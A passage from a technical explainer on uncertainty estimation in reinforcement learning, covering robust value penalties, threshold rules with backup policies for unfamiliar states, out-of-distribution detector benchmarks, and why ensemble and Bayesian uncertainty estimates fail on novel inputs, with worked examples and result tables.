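If the set allows every combination of values between each action's minimum and maximum, the method reduces to SAC-N. If it contains only weighted averages of the networks' vectors, the state in the example is worth 4. An ellipsoidal set subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the policy's average value:

$$\sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat\mu(a') - \Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top \hat\Sigma\,\pi}.$$

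Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the value vectors, and $\Upsilon$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. The covariance shows whether the networks' errors on different actions tend to cancel.

The next table gives results for the smallest data sets on four tasks, averaged over data from risk-seeking, neutral and risk-averse policies. Scores are normalized so that a reference policy scores 100. The ellipsoid covers 90% of the ensemble.

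| Task | SAC-N | Weighted averages | Ellipsoid | Policy that collected the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
| RiverSwim | 47 | 58 | 60 | 5 |
| CartPole | 76 | 74 | 79 | 90 |
| LunarLander | 69 | 74 | 97 | 89 |

The shape of the set mattered most when data were scarce. With a hundred times as much data, SAC-N matched or nearly matched the other methods on the first three tasks and was six points behind the ellipsoid on LunarLander. In the first two tasks, an ellipsoid that covered 90% of the networks did better overall than one that covered them all, so more pessimism was not always better. On the smallest CartPole and machine replacement data sets, every method did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

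ERSAC penalizes only uncertainty about the mean. If the data contain 1,000 pulls of a slot machine's lever, the penalty for pulling it is close to zero, even though each payout is random. A risk-averse user would need a separate penalty for aleatoric uncertainty.

### When one score is enough

Using a single score for both uncertainties is defensible when the agent acts once and cannot learn from the result. The gambling machine has the same total variance after one win in two pulls as after 500 wins in 1,000, so someone who will pull the lever only once has no reason to distinguish the two cases.

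The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when the agent repeats the same decision, even if it learns nothing along the way. Over 100 pulls of the same arm, the noise in individual payouts partly averages out, but a wrong belief about the odds makes the agent's prediction err in the same direction every time. The variance of the average payout is therefore the epistemic variance plus one hundredth of the aleatoric variance.

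| Experience | Total variance, one pull | Variance of the average over 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pulls, 1 win | 25 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 pulls, 500 wins | 25 | 0.27 |

A policy that a company deploys on many machines, or runs for many episodes without further training, is in this position, so its score should give epistemic uncertainty more weight than the total variance does.

For an agent that keeps learning, a combined score also obscures the choice between rewarding and penalizing uncertainty. Adding the total variance as a bonus makes the agent return forever to a risky action it already knows well, while subtracting it as a penalty keeps the agent away from a safe action it has not yet tried. A ratio such as information gain does not protect against risk, and it avoids these two problems only because it measures how quickly the agent can learn.

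Even when the two uncertainties are estimated separately, the user has to decide whether the agent may make mistakes while it learns. UA-DQN's sampling favours an untried action whenever its value might be high, and the aleatoric penalty offers little protection because the agent has no data about that action's risks. This is acceptable in a grid that restarts after a fall. Chenreddy and Delage note that collecting data can be expensive or dangerous in medicine or industrial control, and there the same uncertainty may be a reason to stay with familiar actions.

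## Flagging unfamiliar states

Once training ends, an agent can no longer correct its value estimates after a mistake, so it needs a way to give up control in situations it has not learned to handle. The agent usually estimates both uncertainties before every action, and if either is too high, a simpler controller acts instead.

### Two thresholds and a backup policy

The rule that Hoel and colleagues use for driving has four steps:

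1. Average the networks' predictions and find the action with the highest mean return.
2. For that action, compute the variance of the averaged quantiles (aleatoric) and the variance of the networks' mean returns (epistemic).
3. Take the action if the aleatoric variance is below $\sigma_a^2$ and the epistemic variance is below $\sigma_e^2$.
4. Otherwise, follow a backup policy.

Suppose the thresholds are $\sigma_a = 1.5$ and $\sigma_e = 1$. An action with an aleatoric standard deviation of 1.2 and an epistemic one of 1.6 passes the aleatoric test but fails the epistemic test, so the backup policy acts. Both thresholds are in units of return, so a designer who doubles all rewards must double them too.

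*When to ASK* instead adds the two uncertainties and consults a language model when the sum exceeds one threshold. A familiar state with random outcomes can push the sum over the threshold, and the agent then asks for help it may not need.

The backup policy has to work in states where the agent fails. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, the backup solves an optimization problem based on a physical model of the power grid, so it does not depend on the agent's training data. *SEVI* (2026) gives robots a recovery policy that takes over when the predicted risk or the epistemic uncertainty of the agent's proposed action is too high. The paper advises against learning this policy on the real robot, because the robot would have to practise close to failure. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) falls back on a policy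 that imitates the data set. Imitation avoids actions the agent has overvalued, but it helps little in states unlike any in the data.

### What false alarms and misses cost

Suppose the epistemic standard deviation is 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 in ten familiar states, and 0.6, 1.1, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.5 in five unfamiliar ones. A familiar state above the threshold is a false alarm, and an unfamiliar state below it is a miss. The table applies the false-alarm and miss rates to 1,000 decisions, ten of them in unfamiliar states. Each false alarm carries a penalty of 1 point, and the last three columns give the total penalty for different miss penalties.

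| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 50 | Miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 297 | 0 | 297 | 297 | 297 |
| 1.0 | 99 | 2 | 119 | 199 | 499 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 60 | 300 | 1,200 |

The best threshold is lower when missing an unfamiliar state does more harm. At a threshold of 1.0, false alarms outnumber correct ones by about 12 to 1 (99 to 8) because unfamiliar states are rare.

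Designers seldom have examples of the unfamiliar states their agent will meet, so they often set the threshold from familiar states alone. Those states should come from runs that the agent did not train on, since the networks' predictions tend to differ less on their training data. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses the 99th percentile of scores on familiar states, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% per decision. If false alarms were independent, 26% of 30-decision episodes would contain at least one.

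*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) measured an average epistemic uncertainty of about 0.09 on held-out observations and set the threshold just above it, at 0.1. But if the scores of familiar states vary widely, nearly half of them might still exceed the threshold.

The power-grid study controls the miss rate instead. It compares the agent with a reference policy on held-out states and treats as critical those where the agent breaks more constraints or earns less reward. It then sets the threshold at a low quantile of the epistemic scores in these critical states. With the 5% quantile, for example, the backup policy would handle about 95% of them. This method does not limit false alarms, and the miss rate may change if the agent later meets a different kind of problem.

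To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar states flagged against the share of familiar states flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random unfamiliar state has a higher score than a random familiar one:

$$\text{AUC-ROC} = P(u_{\text{unfamiliar}} > u_{\text{familiar}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u_{\text{unfamiliar}} = u_{\text{familiar}}).$$

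In the example, the unfamiliar state has the higher score in 45 of the 50 possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.90. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC-ROC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar states are, so a detector with an AUC-ROC of 0.90 can still produce 12 false alarms for every correct alarm.

### Ensemble Quantile Networks at an intersection

Hoel and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated 12-metre truck that must cross an intersection and yield to crossing cars. Obstacles hide the cars until the truck is close. Every second, the agent chooses whether to stop, keep its speed or go. It earns 10 points for crossing and loses 10 for a collision or for getting too close to another vehicle. The cars never brake for the truck, which makes collisions more frequent and differences between agents easier to see.

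Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN) consists of ten implicit quantile networks, each with a fixed random prior network scaled by $\beta = 300$. Each new transition enters each network's replay buffer with probability one half. The input gives the position, speed and heading of the truck and of each visible vehicle. Convolutional layers apply the same weights to every surrounding vehicle, and a pooling layer keeps the largest value of each feature, so the order and number of vehicles do not matter. The network combines these features with the truck's state and an encoding of the quantile level, then outputs a return for each action.

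Each agent trained for 3 million steps with five seeds and was then tested on the same 1,000 episodes. The table shows results in dense traffic like that used in training.

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| One quantile network | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Ensemble with priors, means only | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| EQN, no thresholds | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN, $\sigma_a = 1.5$ | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
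| EQN, $\sigma_a = 1.0$ | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN, $\sigma_a = 1.5$ and $\sigma_e = 1.0$ | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

With $\sigma_a = 1.5$, adding the epistemic threshold removed the remaining collisions and lengthened the average crossing by only 1.7 seconds. Lowering the aleatoric threshold to 1.0 also removed them but added 24 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that the epistemic threshold detects dangerous situations that were rare in training. The absolute difference is small, since a 0.3% collision rate means three collisions per 1,000 episodes.

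Users can adjust the aleatoric threshold after training, whereas optimizing for CVaR requires training a new agent for each level. With one quantile network, a threshold of $\sigma_a = 2$ gave 0.2% collisions and a crossing time of 39.2 seconds. Training to maximize the mean of the worst tenth of returns gave the same collision rate but took 45.0 seconds to cross.

#### Faster cars than in training

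The cars' desired speeds were between 10 and 15 metres per second in training. To test unfamiliar situations, Hoel and colleagues raised the maximum in steps to 25. The truck started near the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not add aleatoric uncertainty. Without an epistemic threshold, collisions increased significantly as the cars got faster. A low enough threshold kept collisions close to zero, but more episodes timed out before the truck crossed. In one example, a car approached at 23 metres per second. The agent without the threshold drove into the intersection and hit the car, while the agent with the threshold avoided the collision.

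The backup policy stops the truck if it can still stop before the intersection and otherwise follows the agent's recommendation, so an alarm has no effect once the truck is too close to stop. At the maximum braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, the truck needs about 8 metres to stop from its starting speed of 7 metres per second, and about 38 metres from 15 metres per second.

Collision counts are also an indirect measure of detection, because stopping prevents collisions even when the alarm is false. An agent that stops equally often at random moments would have been a useful control. EQN also took 96 hours to train on a desktop computer, compared with 12 for DQN, although the code was not optimized for speed.

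### Four requirements and four methods

Charpentier and colleagues tested detection more directly. They began with four requirements, or desiderata:

1. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment.
2. An agent that explores by epistemic sampling should learn from fewer steps than one that uses aleatoric sampling.
3. After training, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment.
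4. An agent that uses epistemic sampling should also generalize better to new environments.

Epistemic sampling is Thompson sampling, while aleatoric sampling draws from the predicted return distribution instead.

The study added four uncertainty methods to DQN. Dropout used 80 passes through one network with a drop rate of 0.2, and the ensemble had 80 independently trained networks. Deep kernel learning and posterior networks estimate epistemic uncertainty from how close a state is to the training data, without sampling weights.

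#### Deep kernel learning and posterior networks

In deep kernel learning, a neural network converts the state into a list of features $z$. A separate Gaussian process for each action then predicts the value from those features. Training also places a set of reference points among the features (80 in this study). The variance of the prediction is

$$\sigma^2(z) = \kappa(z,z) - k(z)^\top C\,k(z),$$

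where $\kappa$ measures similarity, $k(z)$ lists the similarities between $z$ and the reference points, and $C$ is a matrix that depends on those points. Far from all of them, $k(z)$ approaches zero and the variance returns to its prior value. The method gives only one variance, so it cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

A posterior network estimates how common a state's features were in training. A density model turns this into a pseudo-count $n$, roughly the number of observations supporting the prediction. The network's predicted mean $m$ is then averaged with a prior mean:

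$$m_{\text{post}} = \frac{n_{\text{prior}}\,m_{\text{prior}} + n\,m}{n_{\text{prior}} + n}.$$

With the study's prior count of 1 and prior mean of 0, averaging the prior mean with a prediction of 8, weighted by their counts, gives 7.92 if $n = 99$ but only 0.73 if $n = 0.1$. A similar average determines the noise level. Epistemic uncertainty rises as $n$ falls. A single pass through the network gives both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

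For networks with ReLU units, a common type, Charpentier and colleagues show that, under some technical assumptions, both methods return to their prior uncertainty as the numbers describing a state grow without limit. This rules out confident predictions for extreme inputs, but not for states just outside the training data.

#### Detection and sampling results

The experiments used five seeds and three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part robot arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). For the most extreme test, the researchers replaced every state with random normal noise. They also made graded changes to the observed states, the actions and the physics of each task. The table summarizes their conclusions.

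| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | Posterior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty falls during training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling learns faster | Yes | Yes | Cannot separate the two | Yes |
| Detects pure noise | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling generalizes better | Yes | Yes | Cannot separate the two | Yes |

Deep kernel learning and posterior networks had very high AUC-ROC scores on pure noise, while dropout and ensembles had poor ones. This test should be easy, because a CartPole episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees (0.26 radians), and 79% of standard normal draws lie outside that range. A rule that checks only the angle would flag 79% of the noise states with almost no false alarms. Since the test is this easy, the poor result for ensembles is more informative than the good results for deep kernel learning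 and posterior networks.

During training, only the posterior network's epistemic uncertainty fell. Charpentier and colleagues relate this to an earlier finding by Osband and colleagues that such estimates may not shrink, but the earlier proof covers dropout, not ensembles. Growing Q-values may also have kept the other estimates from falling. CartPole gives 1 point per step, so an agent's values can rise during training from near 0 to about 87, the discounted return of a full 200-step episode, and differences between networks may grow with them. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each uncertainty to between 0 and 1, so the curves show trends but not sizes.

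For all three methods that separate the uncertainties, epistemic sampling learned much faster than aleatoric sampling, which gave low and unstable rewards. To isolate generalization, the researchers trained the agents with occasional random actions and varied the sampling rule only after training. Epistemic sampling again earned more under all three kinds of change. The comparison shows the harm of aleatoric sampling more clearly than any benefit of epistemic sampling, because drawing from the return distribution makes decisions noisy even in familiar states.

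Stronger changes to states and actions lowered the rewards of every method. Deep kernel learning and posterior networks consistently became more uncertain as the observed states changed, but changes to the actions were the hardest to detect. A faulty motor affects what happens after the agent chooses an action, so the state it observes may still look normal.

### Why did only one of the ensembles work?

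The clearest difference between the two studies is that the ensemble in the driving study had prior networks and the 80-network ensemble did not. Hoel and colleagues found that the scale of the priors had little effect on driving in familiar traffic, but too small a scale made unfamiliar situations difficult to detect. Their ensemble also needed enough members, whereas Charpentier and colleagues saw similar results with 10 to 80 networks. Adding more networks may not help if they all generalize in the same way.

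But an ensemble can detect some kinds of novelty without priors. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of CartPole and looked at versions where the trained agent failed. With a pole four times its normal length, an ensemble reached an AUC-ROC of 0.993, while dropout's best result on any version was 0.780. In Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole, the ensemble's best was 0.619, against 0.727 for dropout. These are the best scores among many altered versions, so they overstate typical performance, but they do show that detection depends heavily on the task and the change.

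The driving study and the noise test also involve different kinds of novelty. Faster cars change one familiar quantity, while random noise changes every part of the state at once and doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Either could be easier for an ensemble to detect, since its networks may make similar predictions even for a state that looks nothing like their training data.

Tuning and measurement probably account for some of the gap too. Hoel and colleagues chose the settings by informal search and showed results for several thresholds, so a reader can pick one that works well on the faster cars. A designer would have to choose one before seeing those cars. A well-chosen threshold doesn't raise the AUC-ROC, which is computed over every state, including those where any action would be safe, whereas the driving study counts only collisions and timeouts.

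Prior networks are the most plausible explanation because the driving study's comparisons support them. A proper test would require running the same ensemble with and without priors on both faster cars and pure noise.

### Disagreement about risk

The variance of the networks' mean returns does not measure disagreement about the shape of the return distribution. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) tried two measures that can detect it: the average 1-Wasserstein distance between pairs of predicted distributions, and the variance of the networks' CVaR estimates. Both average over all available actions, so they describe a state rather than a single action.

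Suppose two networks predict equally likely returns of (−1, 0, 1) and (−10, 0, 10). The means are equal, but the Wasserstein distance is 6, and the CVaRs over the worst third of outcomes are −1 and −10, which have a variance of 20.25. If the second network predicts (−1, 0, 10) instead, the distance is 3 but the CVaR variance is zero, because the predictions differ only in the best outcome. CVaR variance is therefore better for warning of danger, while the Wasserstein distance is better for detecting anything unfamiliar.

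In this study, the agent receives advice from a rule-based expert driver during training when either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty exceeds a chosen percentile of recent values. This threshold adapts as the agent learns, but it is unsuitable as a permanent alarm. At the 90th percentile, about a tenth of steps would exceed it even if every state were familiar and the uncertainty had levelled off.

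The agents learned to cross intersections without traffic signals in CARLA, a driving simulator, from camera images and laser scans. The tests used three unseen intersections and three training seeds. The agents with advice in the table could use the expert for up to half of training. After asking, they followed the expert for the stated number of steps and then drove alone for the same number.

| Agent | Success, traffic density 0.75 | Success, density 1.0 |
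|---|---|---|
| Quantile network, no advice | 67% | 55% |
| CVaR measure, 1 step of advice | 67% | 53% |
| CVaR measure, 5 steps | 74% | 61% |
| Wasserstein measure, 5 steps | 73% | 58% |
| CVaR measure, with test-time stop rule | 76% | 67% |
| Wasserstein measure, with test-time stop rule | 71% | 68% |

The standard deviations are 3 to 7 percentage points, so neither measure is clearly better in this experiment. Following the expert for several steps seems to matter more than the choice of measure. The study did not include a comparison with advice given at random times, which would show how much the uncertainty estimates contributed.

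After training, the stop rule acts as a backup policy that brakes to a stop when aleatoric uncertainty exceeds the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. The rule helped most in the densest traffic, but this does not show that the epistemic measures can detect unfamiliar states, because the rule does not use them.

### Good rankings and late alarms

Some disturbances are hard to spot in a single state. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) introduced test scenarios with disturbances that are correlated over time, along with a detector that extracts features from a series of observations.

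*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in LunarLander. It fitted each detector to 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs per disturbance. Uncertainty scores can drift during a normal episode, so it compared each disturbed step with a normal step at the same point in the episode. Otherwise, drift would look like detection. In runs with no disturbance, one detector separated late steps from early ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.81.

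The ensembles in this benchmark predict the next state instead of the return. One detector measures how much these predictions disagree. Another measures how far the observed next state is from the closest prediction sampled from the ensemble. A third detects unusual patterns over a short window of time. The table gives averages over the nine disturbances, including the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of disturbed steps. A delay of 334 steps means that the episode ended without an alarm.

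| Detector | AUC-ROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the closest prediction | 0.874 | 38% | 272 steps |
| Patterns over time | 0.839 | 38% | 49 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 steps |

Comparing predictions with what happened worked better than measuring disagreement, but it can warn only after the agent has acted. Its alarms also came very late because the threshold was set at the highest error on held-out normal data. When the researchers enlarged every change in the spacecraft's state, this detector had an AUC-ROC of 0.927 but took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm. The time-pattern detector had a slightly lower AUC-ROC of 0.899 but took 27 steps.

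Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration in one environment, not a general ranking of detectors. The low score for disagreement between predicted states may not apply to disagreement between Q-values. The delays show why a detector needs to be tested at the threshold it will actually use, to check that it leaves the backup policy enough time to act.

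## Why the estimates fail on unfamiliar states

The uncertainty estimate stays low in some unfamiliar states. It is itself a prediction, and the networks that make it have no training data there. It can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another or may make it worse.

### Predicted noise is an extrapolation

A network learns the spread of returns only in states for which its training data includes returns. In other states, the predicted spread depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) trained networks with Gaussian heads to predict the next state of simulated robots. They warn that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs and may explode or collapse to zero, which can disrupt planning.

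A single fit can predict high variance in some unfamiliar states and low variance in others. Many Gaussian heads output $\log \sigma^2$, which keeps the variance positive. Suppose a driving agent has only met cars at 10 to 15 metres per second, and its log-variance rises linearly from 0 to 1 over that range, so the variance rises from 1 to 2.7. Extending the line gives a variance of 20 for a car at 25 metres per second and 0.14 for a parked car, although the data include no returns for either case. A risk-averse agent would avoid fast cars regardless of their actual danger and treat the parked car as almost perfectly predictable.

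Chua and colleagues address this by keeping the variance between the lowest and highest values found in training. In the example, this gives 2.7 for the fast car and 1 for the parked one. These numbers are no longer absurd, but they are still guesses, and a state riskier than any in the training data can never be given a variance above the highest value found there.

Clements and colleagues instead use the covariance between two networks, which cancels spread that arises by chance in one of them. In their toy example, with two networks of 50 quantiles each, the covariance captured the noise in the data, and the epistemic estimate was small near the data and large far from it. The cancellation works only if the two networks extrapolate independently. If a return is always 0 but both networks predict (−20, 0, 20), the covariance is 267 and the epistemic estimate is 0, so the method counts all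 of the epistemic uncertainty as noise in the environment.

### Two networks that agree on a wrong value

Suppose a robot walks down corridors and earns about 8 points for reaching the door at the end of each one. One of its sensors detects pits, but no training corridor has a pit, so the sensor always reads 0. In both of the robot's networks, the weights attached to that sensor never affect the training loss, and ordinary weight decay shrinks them to zero. When the robot later meets a corridor with a pit, the sensor reads 1, but both networks multiply that reading by zero and make the same predictions as before.

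| | Low quantile | Middle quantile | High quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Network B | 7.7 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Actual returns | −12 | −10 | −8 | −10 |

The two-network formula gives an epistemic variance of 0.02 and an aleatoric variance of 0.17, corresponding to standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.41. Both are below the driving study's thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5, yet the average prediction of 8.1 is wrong by 18.1 points.

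The mean squared error of the two networks' predictions is 327.62, and their disagreement accounts for only 0.01 of it. Training a hundred networks instead of two would give a more precise estimate of the 0.01 but no information about the other 327.61. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the loss of language models in the same way and calls the parts visible and invisible. The invisible part includes any error caused by the architecture's limited capacity.

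Networks agree like this because they share an architecture, a training method and most of their data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that make predictions about connected items, such as sensors along a road system. The ensemble members started from independent weights but converged to very similar predictions. Their errors grew when the inputs shifted away from the training data, but the ensemble's improvement in log-likelihood stayed below 3%. On one data set, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty achieved a better likelihood, which suggests that the ensemble had too little.

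Young analyzes two cases theoretically. If the training loss determines the prediction, disagreement between ensemble members tends to zero as training continues, however many members there are, even when the data do not determine the answer. If the loss does not determine the prediction, the remaining disagreement is noise from the initial weights. In a linear example where the initial weights have scale $\alpha$ and the prior has scale $\tau$, the ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct value, so starting the weights at a tenth of the prior's scale makes the variance a hundred times too small. Practical ensembles stop training early and fall between these cases.

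#### The experiment with 10 and 100 neurons

The estimators of Clements and colleagues also become unreliable when a network's quantile outputs are correlated. In theory, the outputs of a Bayesian network become uncorrelated as its width goes to infinity, given a normal prior and a likelihood that treats the outputs separately. The paper tests what width is enough in practice.

The test used a toy regression problem with anchored training to compare the spread among 20 outputs of a single network with the spread among 20 separate networks. With 10 neurons per hidden layer, the single network's outputs were strongly correlated and gave poor uncertainty estimates, while the separate networks did much better. With 100 neurons per layer, the single network's estimates came close to those of the separate networks.

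The experiment supports using wide networks when an estimate relies on many outputs from only two networks. It does not test whether separate networks share an error, because the ensemble is the reference. Two networks with 100 neurons per layer could still both predict 8 for the corridor with the pit. The paper also shows representative runs rather than an average over many runs.

#### What keeps the networks apart

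Anchors would help the robot. Suppose for simplicity that the pit sensor's weight adds directly to every quantile, and that its anchor values in the two networks are 3 and −4. Training never changes these weights, so the mean predictions become 11 and 4.2, with an epistemic standard deviation of 4.8. That is enough to trigger the alarm, although it is still far below the actual error of 17.6. A fixed random prior network that receives the sensor's reading has much the same effect.

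Separate training histories also affect how much ensemble members disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained language models that branched off from a shared starting point at different times. Models that branched later disagreed less, and the loss of diversity followed a power law. This is a reason for caution with ensembles that save compute by adding small sets of weights to one trained model or by collecting snapshots from the end of a single run.

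### Extreme inputs

Most value networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. If an input keeps growing in one direction, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, and from there each output changes at a constant rate.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, a ReLU classifier's probability for one class approaches 1 as the input grows in almost every direction. Suppose the scores of a two-class classifier differ by $0.5x$. The classifier is 62% confident at $x=1$, 99.3% at $x=10$ and 99.995% at $x=20$, even if all its training data lie below 1. Scaling down the scores makes it less confident at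 each of these inputs, but it still becomes highly confident at larger ones. If the scores are ten times smaller, it is 99.3% confident at $x=100$.

Charpentier and colleagues apply the result to agents that learn a policy directly, whose action probabilities come from the same kind of output. They add that, with a finite number of samples, neither dropout nor an ensemble guarantees a meaningful uncertainty estimate at extreme states.

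An ensemble of value networks fails differently because it predicts values rather than probabilities. Suppose a faulty sensor reads 100 in a task where no return exceeds 10, and two networks extrapolate with slopes of 1.0 and 1.1. They predict 100 and 110. The epistemic standard deviation is about 7, which is large enough to trigger an alarm, but the average prediction is at least 95 too high. An agent that explores by adding a bonus of one or two standard deviations would strongly favor this state, and one that subtracts the same amount for caution would still overvalue it. If the slopes are equal, the standard deviation is zero and triggers no alarm.

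Networks built from radial basis functions (RBFs), whose units respond only near stored points, do not have this problem. With $K$ classes, Hein and colleagues show that every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest stored point satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the response fades and $\alpha$ measures the size of the weights. For two classes with $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=10$, the probabilities are within 0.01 of one half beyond a distance of 2.5.

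Images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but confident errors still occur. Hein and colleagues therefore also train their classifier on noise images, which make up half of each batch and have a training target of equal confidence in every class. In the stronger version, they search near each noise image for the point where the classifier is most confident and train on that. Confidence fell on noise and on images from unrelated data sets, while test error on the original task stayed similar.

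For an agent whose states are lists of numbers, the simplest protection is to check whether each number lies within its training range. Clipping out-of-range numbers without flagging them makes detection harder than leaving them alone, because they then look like ordinary readings at the edge of the training data.

### New states with familiar features

A network can do something similar to clipping on its own. Its early layers, the encoder, turn a state into features $\phi(s)$, and the later layers receive only those features. If a new state has the same features as a familiar one, the network gives it the same value, quantiles and uncertainty. Training does not require the encoder to preserve details that don't help predict returns in the training data, but one of those details may be the only sign that something is wrong.

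*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes feature collapse as intermediate features becoming more alike during training, which leads to overconfident predictions. It credits the term to van Amersfoort and others (2020).

Suppose a Bayesian last layer has one feature, a prior weight variance of 100 and a noise variance of 25. A state with $\phi=1$ and 1,000 visits has an epistemic variance of 0.025. If the encoder gives an unvisited room a feature of 0.98, the room's variance is $0.98^2 \times 0.025 = 0.024$, so the agent is slightly more certain about the room it has never entered than about the state it has visited 1,000 times.

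Methods that measure distance or density among learned features have the same weakness, because both rooms lie in a crowded part of the feature space. Deep kernel learning and posterior networks have good results on pure noise, but these do not rule out the weakness. Noise changes every number in the state at once, so an encoder is less likely to discard it than a new object in one corner of a camera image.

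One remedy is to constrain the encoder so that distinct states keep distinct features:

$$L_1\,d(s,s') \le \|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\| \le L_2\,d(s,s'),$$

where $d$ is a distance between states and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, but someone has to choose $d$. By raw pixel distance, a flickering light may be a bigger change than a child on the road.

Fixed prior networks can also counter feature collapse if they receive the raw state. Suppose the trained part of an ensemble member has learned to cancel a prior value of 3 in a familiar room, and feature collapse makes it subtract 3 in the new room too. If the prior network outputs 5 there, the remainder is 2, and this remainder will differ between members. A prior that reads the collapsed features instead would output 3 in both rooms and leave no remainder. An ensemble without priors has several encoders,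 but they may all discard the same detail because they train on the same task.

### A better posterior may not help

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) argues that replacing crude approximations to the posterior with exact inference would not fix the estimates on unfamiliar states. Epistemic uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior, and Bayes' rule does not require a prior to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs.

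Suppose an agent models value as proportional to one number in the state, $V = wx$, with $w$ unknown. A single noise-free observation at $x=1$ determines $w$ and leaves no uncertainty at $x=100$. Under an RBF prior, which treats the values of distant states as unrelated, the same observation leaves the uncertainty at $x=100$ unchanged. Inference is exact in both cases, so the difference comes from the prior. The first agent's certainty is justified if value really is proportional to $x$, and badly misplaced if it is not.

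The priors of real networks lie somewhere between these two. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide Bayesian networks, which are Gaussian processes and so allow exact inference. In a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of data, the RBF prior gave low uncertainty near the clusters and high uncertainty elsewhere. With the prior of a ReLU network, the uncertainty matched the location of the data much less closely, partly because the prior uncertainty already varies from place to place. Finite networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved similarly. In a further test on images of handwritten digits, exact inference gave a familiar digit much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing.

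The same study found that networks with cosine units behave like the RBF prior. Consistent with this, Diaz-Bone and colleagues later found that cosine priors keep their spread between clusters of data, while ordinary ReLU priors lose it there.

A prior that is good for detecting unfamiliar inputs can be bad for prediction. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with an RBF prior and with one that assumed a repeating pattern. The periodic prior halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty no longer indicated where the data were. That is appropriate when the pattern is known to repeat. An agent that generalizes well will not treat every new state as unknown, so its designer has to decide which kinds of novelty it should flag. D'Angelo and Henning also suggest drawing inputs from regions of low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data, which doesn't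 require guessing in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

#### Bayesian averaging on corrupted images

More accurate sampling can make predictions worse on unfamiliar inputs. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. They sampled networks' weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which took a lot of computation. On ordinary test images, the sampled networks' averaged predictions were more than 5 percentage points more accurate than those of a conventionally trained network. On the most heavily pixelated images, the averaged predictions were right 44% of the time, against 69% for the conventional network.

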